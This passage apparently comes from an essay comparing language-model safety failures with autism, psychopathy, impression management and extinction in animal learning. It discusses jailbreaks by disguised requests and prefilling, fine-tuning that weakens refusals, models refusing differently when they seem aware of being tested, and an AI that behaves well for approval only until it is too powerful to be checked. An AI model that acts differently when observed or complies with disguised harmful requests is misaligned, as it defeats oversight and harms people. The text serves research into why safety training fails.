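Bollen and van Grunsven's charge of a double standard is fair, but another of their arguments makes the hypothesis hard to test. They say that difficulties between two autistic people need not count against it, because both may have absorbed non-autistic norms. If good understanding between autistic people supports the hypothesis and poor understanding does not weaken it, researchers need to say beforehand what evidence would count against it.

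If Milton is even partly right, theory of mind tests may partly measure unfamiliarity with non-autistic people rather than a general inability. The autism research centre CRAE likewise says the evidence contradicts the claim that autistic people "lack" theory of mind, in *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, its summary of a 2025 paper by Long, Catmur and Bird.

Similarly, a model that sorts harms differently from people could fail a probe based on human categories even if it can recognise harm. But jailbreaks differ from mutual misunderstandings because the person who disguises a harmful request wants the model to misread it.

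### Understanding without concern

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared psychopathy directly with autism in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one were autistic, and another 21 had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callousness. The rest had conduct problems alone or none of these conditions.

The boys rated how much they would care about a victim's feelings after an act of aggression, and how much fear or guilt they would feel in various situations. They also took two tests of perspective-taking, one using a story about hidden chocolate and the other using films of triangles like those in the 2018 study of adolescents. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less concern for victims than the comparison boys, but their perspective-taking was not significantly different. Autistic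 boys had difficulty with perspective-taking, but reported concern and emotions similar to those of the comparison boys.

The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difficulty with perspective-taking in the boys with psychopathic tendencies. The ratings of concern were also self-reports, so a callous boy might have claimed to care, but that would have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

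These results support the view that psychopathy more closely matches models that recognise harm and still comply than compensation does. But psychopathy implies a lasting lack of concern that is hard to change by training. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* links psychopathy to difficulty recognising fear and sadness in others, which interferes with learning what to avoid. Language models, by contrast, easily learn to refuse. No one has shown whether models have anything like an emotional response to another's distress.

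### Behaving well for an audience

People can manage impressions without having a hidden difficulty or a lack of concern. *Reclaiming selfhood* accepts that autistic and non-autistic people both do this, but argues that autistic masking differs because it aims to conceal an autistic identity across many areas of life. Petrolini and colleagues report that some researchers think camouflaging differs from impression management only in degree, while others think it involves hiding one's true self in a more harmful way. Few studies have compared autistic and non-autistic people on both camouflaging and impression management.

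If models managed impressions, their behaviour would depend on what the audience seemed to want. The research on test awareness partly fits this, since models' refusal rates varied with the kind of test they mentioned in their reasoning.

Impression management does not explain why prefilling works, since the audience stays the same. It could partly explain why fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusals, because those examples are evidence that someone now wants harmful answers. But fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakens refusals, without providing any such evidence.

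### Extinction and fine-tuning

A rat that gets food for pressing a lever gradually stops pressing once the food stops. Psychologists call this extinction. Bouton's *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* reviews evidence that the animal keeps the original learning and stores new learning alongside it, so the lever has two meanings, like an ambiguous word.

In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues name four ways the old response can come back. In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, the animal gets free food and starts pressing again. In rapid reacquisition, pressing earns food again and the animal relearns quickly.

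Three of these have rough counterparts in language models, if we treat safety training as suppressing harmful answers a model could already give after pretraining. A disguised request that gets a harmful answer resembles renewal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples resembles rapid reacquisition. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions is a little like reinstatement, because it rewards compliance without any harmful request. Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart, because a model's parameters don't change without training.

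Safety training may be closer to punishment than to extinction, because it often gives harmful answers a low score instead of just no longer rewarding them. This makes little difference to the prediction, because *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that when either procedure takes place in a different setting, animals seek the reward again once they return to the original one.

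*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a forum post by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, applies extinction the other way round, to the loss of good behaviour. For example, a puppy that has learned not to jump up on people starts doing it again if nobody enforces the rule at home. The post also describes new learning that overrides old, as when a dog steals a whole turkey and forgets years of training. It lists ideas from animal training and reports no experiments on models.

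This version suggests that fine-tuning suppresses refusals rather than erasing them. The table shows what we would expect under each comparison when a safety-trained model is then briefly trained on harmless examples.

| Comparison | What underlies good behaviour | Effect of harmless new training | How good behaviour returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Difficulty understanding others | Little or none | With rest or support, without relearning |
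| Psychopathy | Understanding without concern | Little or none | Slowly, if at all |
| Impression management | Understanding and a wish to make a good impression | Little, unless the audience seems to want something else | As soon as the audience's wishes change |
| Extinction | Old and new learning stored together | Good behaviour may weaken | Through quick relearning or a return to the old context |

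Extinction fits best because harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, a few safety examples can restore them, and the models still show internal signs of recognising harm. Extinction also helps explain why models trained on harmless requests for lists or poems became most vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style, since context-dependent learning should show most strongly in the context where it took place.

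A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on harmless tasks in one distinctive format, then make harmful requests both in that format and in the one its developers used for safety training. If refusals held up better in the safety-training format, the fine-tuning would have partly suppressed them. If they were equally weak in both, it would probably have overwritten them. The experiment should use several pairs of formats, in case some formats produce more refusals than others even without the fine-tuning.

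Quick relearning is weaker evidence because it may only show that refusing is easy to learn. Animals do not always relearn quickly either, since *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* also cites a 1986 study of slow reacquisition. Extinction does not explain why protecting the first few tokens or starting with smaller training steps can prevent much of the damage, or why narrow training can cause emergent misalignment. It fits the pattern of loss and recovery better than the other comparisons do, but the explanation based on early tokens explains more of the mechanism.

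The neuroscientist's post also offers a simple alternative explanation for the novelty prediction. A dog that learns to sit during a class in the park may not sit at home, because it treats the park as part of the command. Trainers prevent this by varying the place, the person and the reward. A model's refusals could fail in a new setting for the same reason, even if the model has no hidden deficit.

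### Would AI need human-like social drives?

In one forum exchange, a commenter compared AI with autism more directly, suggesting that an AI would be in an exaggerated version of an autistic person's position. It would need an explicit model of human minds because it would lack the evolutionary history that helps people understand one another intuitively. The commenter doubted that such an AI would naturally come to want what people want. Someone else replied that AI had already mastered other things that seemed to require human intuition, such as Go, and might do the same with social understanding.

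The study of 96 boys shows why this comparison should treat understanding and concern separately. The autistic boys had difficulty with perspective-taking but were no less concerned for victims, so needing an explicit model of other people does not imply caring less about them. The results for the boys with psychopathic tendencies suggest that someone can understand other people intuitively without being concerned about them.

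Another forum writer has proposed building concern into AI from the start. Programmers would choose what a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does finds rewarding, including other people's happiness and their approval. The writer warns that an AI that cared only about happiness might drug everyone, and that one that behaved well for approval might stop once it was too powerful for anyone to hold to account. The writer hopes that wanting approval could develop into pride in being honest and helpful even when nobody is watching, as it seems to in some people.

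The safety training of current language models resembles a reward for approval, but it works by adjusting parameters and does not show that the model wants approval. An AI with human-like drives would be a different design, so the failures of today's models to refuse harmful requests cannot show whether such drives would make an AI safe. A successful proposal for a brain-like AI would also not by itself fix those failures.
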